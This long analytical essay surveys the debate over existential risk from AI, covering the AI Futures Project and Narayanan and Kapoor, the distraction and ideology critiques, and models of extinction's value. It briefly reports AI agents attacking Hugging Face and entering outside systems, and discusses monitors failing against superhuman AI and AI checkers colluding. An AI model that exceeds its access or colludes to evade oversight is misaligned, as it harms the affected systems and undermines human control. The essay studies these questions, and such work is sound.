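The AI Futures Project's stronger point is that most of the economy could adopt AI slowly without affecting its scenario, which requires rapid adoption only by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are better than anyone at using their own products. Electrification took decades because thousands of factory owners had to rebuild, but a company that uses AI to improve AI has to reorganise only itself. This answers the argument from slow diffusion, but only until a superintelligence exists. The superintelligence would still have to deal with factories and officials. The AI Futures Project suggests that it could help to cut the red tape, but this assumes it would have much of the power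 that Narayanan and Kapoor want to withhold.

The AI Futures Project also rejects the idea that AI progress has a fixed speed limit. It argues that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the decades that self-driving cars needed may show only that current AI learns inefficiently from data. A commenter who had taught adults to ride motorcycles doubted this comparison, because learners seem to already have much of the balance and coordination they need. In response to the claim that superintelligence is a meaningless idea, the AI Futures Project says that size is also hard to define, yet a jumbo jet is bigger than a person. It sees no reason why today's best people should be at the limit of forecasting or persuasion.

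The two sides are closer on control. The AI Futures Project wants audits and monitoring for systems of roughly human ability, but expects these measures to fail against much more capable ones. It compares the problem with espionage, where an agency with excellent computer security must still worry that its employees are working for the enemy. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, it warns that AI systems meant to defend people could themselves be misaligned.

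The AI Futures Project argues that setting aside speculative risks is both incoherent and dangerous. Skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of death from nuclear war have differed tenfold, so that risk has no solid probability either. The harms that Narayanan and Kapoor do take seriously, such as a loss of social trust, are no easier to calculate. In early 2020, some people dismissed Covid-19 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. The project thinks their mistake was to treat great uncertainty as certainty of safety.

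Expected value supports the AI Futures Project here. If there is a 90% chance that catastrophic misalignment is impossible and a 10% chance that its risk is 20%, the overall risk is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20% = 2%.

A 2% risk from AI would be as serious as any other 2% risk with the same consequences. But Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty about speculative risks, not to ignore them. Their asteroid example shows why this can be sensible. Astronomers had until 2032 to take more measurements, so nobody needed to be evacuated in 2025. Whether the same patience makes sense for AI depends on whether the decisive evidence would arrive before the disaster, and the two sides disagree about that.

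Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to plan for what comes after the world they describe. The AI Futures Project guesses that they think this is 50 to 100 years away, and argues that leaving the problem to our children would still be wrong, citing climate change and antibiotic resistance as problems people wish they had tackled decades earlier. It nevertheless calls Narayanan and Kapoor about 75% allies, and denies wanting to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. It argues that a treaty slowing the leading companies would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment.

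### The joint statement

In July 2025 members of both camps attended a workshop where they tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. In November *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed eleven points on which the camps agreed.

The most important disagreements concern "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. Both camps agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years. They thought nobody could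 build strong AGI in a laboratory by scaling up language models, because it would need to learn from the real world at the real world's pace.

Both camps thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure on their own. They wanted independent audits and more expertise in government, and thought a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous.

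A government could therefore adopt a substantial programme without deciding which side is right. The two sides agree least about what to do as strong AGI approaches. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful, whereas Kokotajlo and his colleagues consider it essential because they expect every other form of control to fail against increasingly superhuman systems.

### How the evidence of 2026 bears on the dispute

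AI became much more capable in 2026, while firms' adoption and output grew more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted a gap of this kind, but their opponents had in effect predicted it too, since they signed a statement that they expected gradual diffusion until strong AGI arrives. The gap therefore doesn't show which side is right. High benchmark scores don't either, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected them and think they show little about real work.

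Evidence from AI research itself would be more informative, since the fast scenario depends on automating that research. Narayanan and Kapoor's August 2026 essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, presents early evidence from two case studies. Two cases are very few, and the title sensibly limits the claim to current agents. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI learns to improve itself recursively.

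Other evidence from 2026 is awkward for both camps. Their statement assumed that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and couldn't work autonomously for long, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July hardly fit that description. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a position between that of cybersecurity specialists and that of AI safety researchers, who largely saw a crisis for alignment.

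### The "big tent" essay

After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, most commentators either believed the warnings of extinction or called them a marketing trick. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, considers a third possibility, that the warnings are sincere but wrong and make AI less safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor first concede a great deal to the safety movement. In 2019, before Covid-19, an international panel warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least eleven high-level panels have made since 2009. Cybersecurity is in a worse state, because few specialists even model a catastrophic failure. Narayanan and Kapoor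 find Amodei's warning about agents taking over the internet somewhat hyperbolic but worth studying. They also credit effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, for using expected value to expose such neglect. But they object to applying the same method to extinction by AI or to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important features of what we do now.

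In Gallup polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the summer's agent attacks produced only a few headlines and Coxon's prediction of extinction vastly more, even though they consider the hacking risk much better grounded. They also question whether more urgent public warnings lead to better policy.

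Their own history of pandemic policy makes it hard to blame the neglect on talk of extinction, because governments ignored sober, well-costed warnings for years before most people had heard of AI risk. The summer's attacks had also attracted little attention before Coxon spoke. His warning may have drawn attention away from the better-grounded risks, or brought them to a large audience for the first time.

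Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor already want audits, incident reports and better preparation for disasters, so they could join a movement that asked its members only to support these measures, but not one that required them to believe in imminent extinction.

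## The charge that extinction talk serves power and hides present harms

Narayanan and Kapoor treat warnings of extinction as sincere but mistaken. Other critics care less about whether the warnings are true than about who gains and loses when people repeat them. They make four charges, often in the same article.

Critics say that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI already harms. They also say it serves AI companies' commercial interests by advertising their products and inviting rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Some trace the idea of existential risk to an ideology they reject. Others question the legitimacy of a small, unelected group defining both the danger and the remedy.

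Each charge could be true without the others. For example, a scientist with no shares in any company might still distract people from present harms, and a company might profit from a correct warning.

### Distraction from present harms

Suppose the police arrest a man because a face-recognition program has confused him with someone else. He needs rules about how the police use the program. If his legislature has time for only one AI bill this year and chooses one about superintelligence, it won't pass those rules. Critics think this sort of thing happens constantly, with research grants and newspaper space as well as with laws.

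Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected examples of this charge from the press. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and loss of privacy. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that dwelling on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

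Swoboda and colleagues turned these complaints into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second premise is that if the talk has those effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether such an effect would distract anyone from present harms.

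They found little support for most of this. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it both excited investors and frightened researchers. The money could also pay for work on both present and future harms. Companies do respond to present harms that embarrass them. In February 2024, for example, Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

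Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also noted that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Both examples are now out of date. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and later that year California enacted SB 53, which New York and Illinois followed with their own laws on catastrophic risk. Those laws may not have displaced other AI legislation, because a legislature can pass several AI bills in one session, but it is no longer true that politicians reject such proposals.

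Swoboda and colleagues also defend the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which emphasised existential risk, by comparing it to climate summits that concentrate on global warming rather than habitat loss. In making this comparison, they concede that a summit can cover only a limited number of topics, which was the critics' point. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of the academic literature, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) go further and write that resources spent on one imagined future inevitably come from another future or from a present problem. "Inevitably" is too strong, because a frightening prospect can also attract money that would otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI.

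Swoboda and colleagues grant that there may be some distraction. For example, a company worried about bias might spend its time cleaning its training data, which someone worried about AI takeover might consider useless. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause in training. His affiliation doesn't invalidate the analysis, but it is relevant in a dispute about who shapes the discussion.

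### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, directly tested part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

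Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

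The existential headlines worked as one would expect. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction charge were right about public opinion, they should also have lowered the ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi report these changes, relative to the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
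|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With a 5% threshold, a researcher who tests 69 false hypotheses should expect three or four of them to look true by chance.

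The only result that favours the distraction charge is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which just missed statistical significance. It didn't recur in the larger third study. The figures Hoes and Gilardi report for that study imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. In every group, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

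This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* reads much more into the study, citing it as proof that the common claim of distraction is untrue. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

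A rating scale lets people care more about one thing without caring less about another, but a budget doesn't. Suppose a foundation divides $100 million between two causes in proportion to its staff's concern about them. The staff rate biased algorithms at 8 and extinction at 4, so work on bias gets 8/12 of the money, or $67 million. They then read some frightening headlines and raise extinction to 6. They are as worried about bias as ever, but its share is now

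8/14 of $100 million, or $57 million.

Hoes and Gilardi's participants could all have behaved like these staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and the agendas of institutions. To settle that, somebody would have to track funding and parliamentary time over several years and estimate how they would otherwise have been allocated.

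There is also some evidence that talking about extinction is a poor way to rouse the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns centred on existential risk haven't produced sustained mobilisation. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about harms that affect people's daily lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If they are right, campaigners worried about extinction have a strategic reason to talk about present harms too.

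### Whether better conduct would be enough

Some critics think research on AI takeover is unnecessary because ordinary measures against human failings would prevent disaster anyway. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. Its premise is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only with the help of human failings, such as carelessness, greed or poor foresight. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk, and we have good reasons to reduce them whatever we think about extinction. On this view, there is little need to spend much on superintelligence scenarios.

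Swoboda and colleagues doubt the starting premise because several research teams might each behave sensibly and still publish results that become dangerous only when somebody combines them. A defender could answer that not foreseeing the combination was a human failing. But if every bad outcome counts as a human failing, the premise is true and implies only that people should avoid mistakes.

It is also hard to say which mistakes matter without studying the scenarios that, according to the argument, we should neglect. For instance, a regulator who wants to prevent carelessness has to decide whether letting one AI system check another's work is careless. That depends partly on whether the two systems might collude, which is a question about AI takeover.

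Swoboda and colleagues add that experts such as Hinton and LeCun disagree so sharply that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong, which gives little reason to trust people to spot their own errors. They also doubt that people could rely on later checkpoints to stop a superintelligence once it existed. Still, they accept that curbing ordinary human failings would reduce many serious risks. The argument is a much stronger case for spending on those measures than for spending nothing on the rest.

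### Whether catastrophe should define AI safety

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that researchers have made the competition between present and future harms worse by defining their field badly. Many people in AI safety define it, openly or in effect, as preventing catastrophes from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. A study of biased hiring software would then belong to AI safety as much as a study of deceptive superintelligence.

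Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the narrow definition of AI safety partly because present and catastrophic harms often have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because they were in its training data. Most technical safety research also uses existing models. Two teams could run similar experiments, and under the narrow definition only the one that added a paragraph about future catastrophe would be doing AI safety. They see this as gatekeeping, since the people most likely to add the paragraph already believe in the catastrophe.

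They also worry that a narrow definition makes "safety-washing" easier, because a company could advertise a commitment to safety that covers only distant risks while resisting regulation of the product it sells today. They want laboratories to stop separating "ethics" and "safety" teams, and they want researchers on present and distant harms to publish in the same places.

Someone who fears extinction might object that research on it would lose priority in a wider field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority. If extinction research prevents more harm than other research, it will still rank first when projects are judged on their merits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it won't rank first, but they don't do the calculation.

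A wider definition would bring both groups into the same discussion, which may well be worth doing, but they would still disagree about how to spend the money because their estimates of the risk differ. At Hubinger's 10%, the expected loss is 830 million lives, so a project that removed one hundredth of the risk would save an expected 8.3 million. Hardly any project on hiring software could match that, but at Huang's estimate of zero, the project to reduce the risk would save nobody.

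Harding and Kirk-Giannini would also exclude much work on questions of power and legitimacy from AI safety, because they say such questions are not naturally about reducing harm. Some critics of extinction talk are concerned almost entirely with those questions.

### Commercial interest

A company that calls its product a possible threat to humanity also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Gebru regards talk of existential threats as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies, and distrusts anyone who switches from praising AI to warning about it. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that the spectre of all-powerful AI "works to the advantage of tech firms" because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

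Other critics suspect that AI companies want regulation as long as they can afford to comply with it. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 50% for a rival that takes in $20 million. The large company might gladly pay if the rule put its rival out of business.

The state laws that target catastrophe mostly avoid this, because they impose no duties on a small firm that never trains a frontier model. They would apply to a newcomer trying to compete at the frontier, but it would already be spending so much on computing that $10 million would make little difference.

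Companies' conduct fits a modest version of the charge better than the strong one. If companies warned of catastrophe mainly to obtain favourable rules, one would expect them to support rules about catastrophe. Yet OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, opposed SB 1047. Swoboda and colleagues note that industries such as tobacco and energy have typically played down the dangers of their products. A company that wanted to profit from fear would also have no reason to silence employees who might raise the alarm, but Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks.

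In August 2026, OpenAI delayed a training run, which gave its rivals time to catch up. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than any statement, because a company gives up almost nothing by issuing a frightening press release. But OpenAI also had its reputation and legal position to protect after one of its models had got into outside systems.

Amodei's call for a slower pace is harder to interpret. Slowing down could lose Anthropic a great deal of business, but he mainly wants companies to slow down together, and an agreement that slowed everyone equally would tend to keep today's leaders ahead. He could be motivated by both concern about risk and commercial interest, and an outsider couldn't separate the two from anything he has written.

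Commercial interest also explains the denials. A slowdown would probably reduce Nvidia's sales, which gives Huang a reason to play down the danger. If an interest in the outcome discredits Amodei's warning, it also discredits Huang's reassurance, and we have to judge the arguments on their merits. Many of the people who warn of the danger have no such interest. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would end much of the industry's business.

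In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), the philosopher Huw Price criticises *Nature* for questioning scientists' motives instead of assessing what they said. He recalls the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts for the booster rockets, had warned that the seals might fail in the cold, but NASA officials responded with disdain and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Price argues that people with something to lose often disparage those who bring unwelcome news, and that a well-run institution tries to ignore the disparagement unless it bears on whether the advice is credible.

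The example fits some of the people now warning about AI better than others. The Thiokol engineers argued against a launch their employer wanted, while the heads of AI companies warn about a technology they continue to build and sell. That is a fair reason to examine their proposals closely, especially where they ask the public to trust them, but it is no reason to think the technology is safe.

### Ideology

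Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres study where the ambition to build superhuman AI came from. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism (using technology to overcome human limits), extropianism (an early, very optimistic form of it), singularitarianism (the expectation of an intelligence explosion), cosmism (the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe), rationalism (here, the online movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing), effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their 2024 paper as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in the field.

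Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the goal of building AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They think the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread among people who want to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while their makers talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly, instead of a machine that is supposed to do everything.

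This criticism has a historical basis. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Bostrom's founding paper of 2002 listed "dysgenic" pressures among existential risks, meaning that intellectually talented people might have too few children, though he thought the process too slow to matter. In an essay for Truthdig's *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, Torres also traces AI's boosters and its doomsayers to the same set of ideas. This helps explain why some of the people who most fear superintelligence, such as Yudkowsky, originally wanted to build it.

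None of this shows that a superintelligence would be safe. Statisticians rightly still use correlation, though Francis Galton, who developed the idea, also coined the word "eugenics". The argument for expecting sudden extinction concerns an AI's goals, training and power. Someone who finds transhumanism repellent could accept every step of that argument, and could object to the death of eight billion living people without holding any view about the far future.

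The origin of an idea can still affect how much weight to give agreement. If twenty researchers formed their views on the same forum, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of twenty who reached the same conclusion separately. Origin also affects definitions, because people who hoped for a technological paradise defined what would count as losing it. A commentary from CAPAS, a centre for apocalyptic studies at Heidelberg University, suggests that under Bostrom's definition, any political movement that held back progress towards a technological utopia might count as an existential risk.

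Grouping seven movements together can also hide disagreements, since people with the same influences may want opposite laws. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares how MIRI, DAIR and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen write about technology. Andreessen presents it as a source of moral progress and the only lasting source of growth, while MIRI expects it to end in catastrophe. Bareis and colleagues nevertheless claim that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped to bring the existential-risk agenda into the centre of American policymaking. That claim is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's own views, or with the fact that the president calls the danger a hoax.

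### What the academic papers leave out

Bareis and colleagues looked for unstated assumptions in writing on existential risk. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science, and kept 81 papers after removing duplicates and irrelevant results. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

Many of the papers present AI as a competitor that has to beat people at games and tests. A considerable share link loss of control to consciousness or sentience, usually without showing that a machine could have either. Two authors recommend creating humanoid robots as "heirs" to our species. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, investment, laws and political conflicts that AI development depends on. Bareis and colleagues therefore offer readers a checklist of questions, such as who owns the infrastructure in a given forecast, what would prove that people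 had lost control, and whether the author stands to gain from the attention.

These are good questions, and the failings Bareis and colleagues found seem real. But they assessed a body of writing, and badly argued papers can have true conclusions. They also left out much of the best writing on the subject. They included only peer-reviewed papers in the two databases, and they acknowledge that this doesn't capture every view in the field. MIRI's case, which appears mainly in books and essays, doesn't require a machine to be conscious, only to work persistently towards a goal. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is almost entirely about economic and political conditions, came out after their search.

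The review concludes that policymakers should regard out-of-control AI as a "wishful worry", a problem it would be nice to have instead of today's. Six months after the review appeared, AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody died, but the attack makes the phrase look complacent.

### Legitimacy

Cremer and Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021) as insiders. Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They considered the study of global catastrophes vital, but thought the existing approach was unfit for the purpose and perhaps even dangerous.

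They called that approach techno-utopian. In a version of the paper published in 2024, Cremer and Kemp describe it as a mix of utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions, under which an existential catastrophe means the loss of a huge amount of future value. Most people don't hold these values, yet the field often speaks for humanity. Cremer and Kemp also consider the approach undemocratic, because it suits the interests of elites who contribute to the danger.

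A few donors had great influence on what the field studied. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation created by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had granted $196 million for potential risks from AI, not all of them existential, and a further $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics. These figures don't show that research on present harms lost funding, because the donors might otherwise have spent the money on something else.

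Preventing existential catastrophe can conflict with democracy. Suppose 90% of humanity voted, in a free and fair referendum, to halt technological development for good at its present level. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, that would be permanent stagnation and therefore an existential catastrophe. Anyone whose highest priority was preventing existential catastrophe would have a reason to stop the decision from taking effect.

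A defender of the field can answer that people with unusual values are often the ones who notice a neglected problem. A charity for a rare disease doesn't need most voters to share its enthusiasm, and the Thiokol engineers didn't need a mandate to say that the seals might fail. A longtermist would add that today's voters don't represent future people, who would also lose everything.

This defence justifies issuing warnings much better than it justifies deciding what to do about them. Background checks for laboratory staff are a small imposition that an elected government can introduce and later repeal. Putting Bostrom's camera round every neck would change everyone's life to guard against a danger that a few philosophers had described, and might leave nobody able to object. Acting on everyone's behalf is easier to justify when the danger is defined narrowly, because people who would never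 agree on what the future is for can agree that they don't want to die. That is one reason Cremer and Kemp want the field to study extinction separately from any vision of utopia.

They asked for a greater variety of definitions, methods and frameworks, and some of that has happened, partly outside the field. The legislators who passed SB 53 set their own threshold for catastrophe, and voters can remove those legislators. The companies' own thresholds are a harder case because voters have no say in them. The outside evaluators Amodei proposes would let other people watch how a company applied its thresholds, but the companies would still agree on a pace among themselves before governments did.

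## Whether extinction deserves special moral weight

If only deaths count, a 10% chance of human extinction is as bad as a pandemic certain to kill 10% of humanity. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason to think otherwise in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he thought most people would believe the opposite.

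Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. Today, the 99% war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and killing the rest would add only 83 million deaths. But the survivors could rebuild, perhaps over centuries, and have descendants for as long as the Earth stayed habitable. Parfit's comparison depends on that recovery. If the survivors could never rebuild, the war that spared them would itself be an existential catastrophe, and much of the difference would disappear.

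*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) cites a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when people were prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Many people who disagree with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad may not have been thinking about the future, though such prompts also steer people towards an answer.

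### The size of the possible future

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom tried to estimate what extinction would take away. He supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and we would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives for every second we delayed settling it. If computers could simulate human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

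This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom concluded instead that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay loses some of the future and extinction loses all of it. If a settled supercluster would last a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk costs as much as a delay of

0.01 × 1 billion = 10 million years.

Any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Bostrom therefore told utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". His 2013 paper recommended maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

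The argument applies even if humans never leave Earth. If a billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, 10¹⁶ people will live in total. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save an expected 100 million lives, though whether anyone should act on such tiny probabilities is a separate question.

In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead identifies four ethical judgements that support this reasoning: that it is important that people exist in the future, that an extra period of flourishing is worth no less because many others came before it, that benefits don't lose value by coming later, and that we should maximise expected value even in a one-off gamble with a low probability and high stakes. Beckstead accepts all four, but someone who rejects even one may be able to resist the conclusion.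 Thorstad, who also disputes the prospect of an intelligence explosion, raises an objection that applies even if all four are right.

### How high risk reduces the value of survival

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, points out that surviving this century doesn't guarantee surviving the next. Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

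v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, that is only 4v, or four centuries' worth. At 0.1% it is 999v.

Suppose a project reduces the risk by a fraction f, but only in this century. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, which comes to v/r. The project therefore gains

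f × r × v/r = f × v.

The level of risk, r, cancels out of the calculation of the project's value. If r is 20% and the project removes a tenth of that risk, the chance of survival rises from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. If r is 2%, the same project raises the chance of survival from 98% to only 98.2%, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is still 0.1v.

A tenth of the value of a century of human life is large but not astronomical. A project that removed a trillionth of the risk would gain a trillionth of that value, which for 8.3 billion people is about ten months of one person's life. Multiplying the same reduction in a 20% risk by 10¹⁶ future lives gives 2,000 lives. To get that larger figure, we have to assume that if humanity survives this century, it will also survive the next ten million centuries.

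Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If the project removes one percentage point of risk instead of a fixed fraction, it gains 0.5v when the risk is 2% but only 0.05v when it is 20%. Even removing a tenth of a 20% risk in every future century gains only 0.56v. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, removing a tenth of a 20% risk this century gains 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, it gains 4.5v. At a risk of 0.02%, the gains in both growth cases are much larger, at 500v and about 5 million v. On these assumptions, the higher someone thinks the risk is, the weaker their grounds for calling its reduction astronomically valuable.

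### A time of perils

The result changes dramatically if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century after it. Surviving this century is then worth

v + v × 0.9999/0.0001 = 10,000v.

Removing a tenth of this century's risk still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so it gains 0.02 × 10,000v = 200v. The same project is now worth 2,000 times as much as before.

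The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a dangerous period the "time of perils". For Bostrom's argument to work, it has to be short, and the risk afterwards has to be very low. If the danger lasts several centuries, surviving this one gives humanity only a chance of reaching safety. Thorstad's formula gives these gains from cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
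|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to a person's own life. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards, should do almost anything to survive the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

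It is hard to explain why the risk would fall by a factor of 2,000. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and technology will probably keep advancing. Bostrom's own image of invention as drawing balls from an urn suggests that later centuries will bring more chances of disaster.

Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its power, and Ord expects it to acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague. Unity would help, because a country that considers only its own citizens undervalues everyone else's safety. But India and China each have more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would consider less than seven times as many people as either does, and about 25 times as many as the United States does. It might therefore take extinction more seriously, but that alone wouldn't make the risk thousands of times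 smaller.

A better argument comes from economics. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose by dying. They should therefore spend a growing share of their income on safety. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, existential risk is proportional to

C^ε / H^β,

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and ε and β say how strongly each affects the risk. Under a range of assumptions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero.

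Thorstad objects that most of the feared risk comes from technologies such as AI and synthetic biology, not from consumption. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a machine that can deflect an asteroid from the Earth could be used to steer one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, whereas each country would rather let others pay.

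Settling other planets would protect humanity from a supervolcano or an asteroid, but Ord puts all natural risks combined at only one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. A Mars colony would offer much less protection from an engineered disease that could travel by spaceship, or from a superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, but they are many millennia away.

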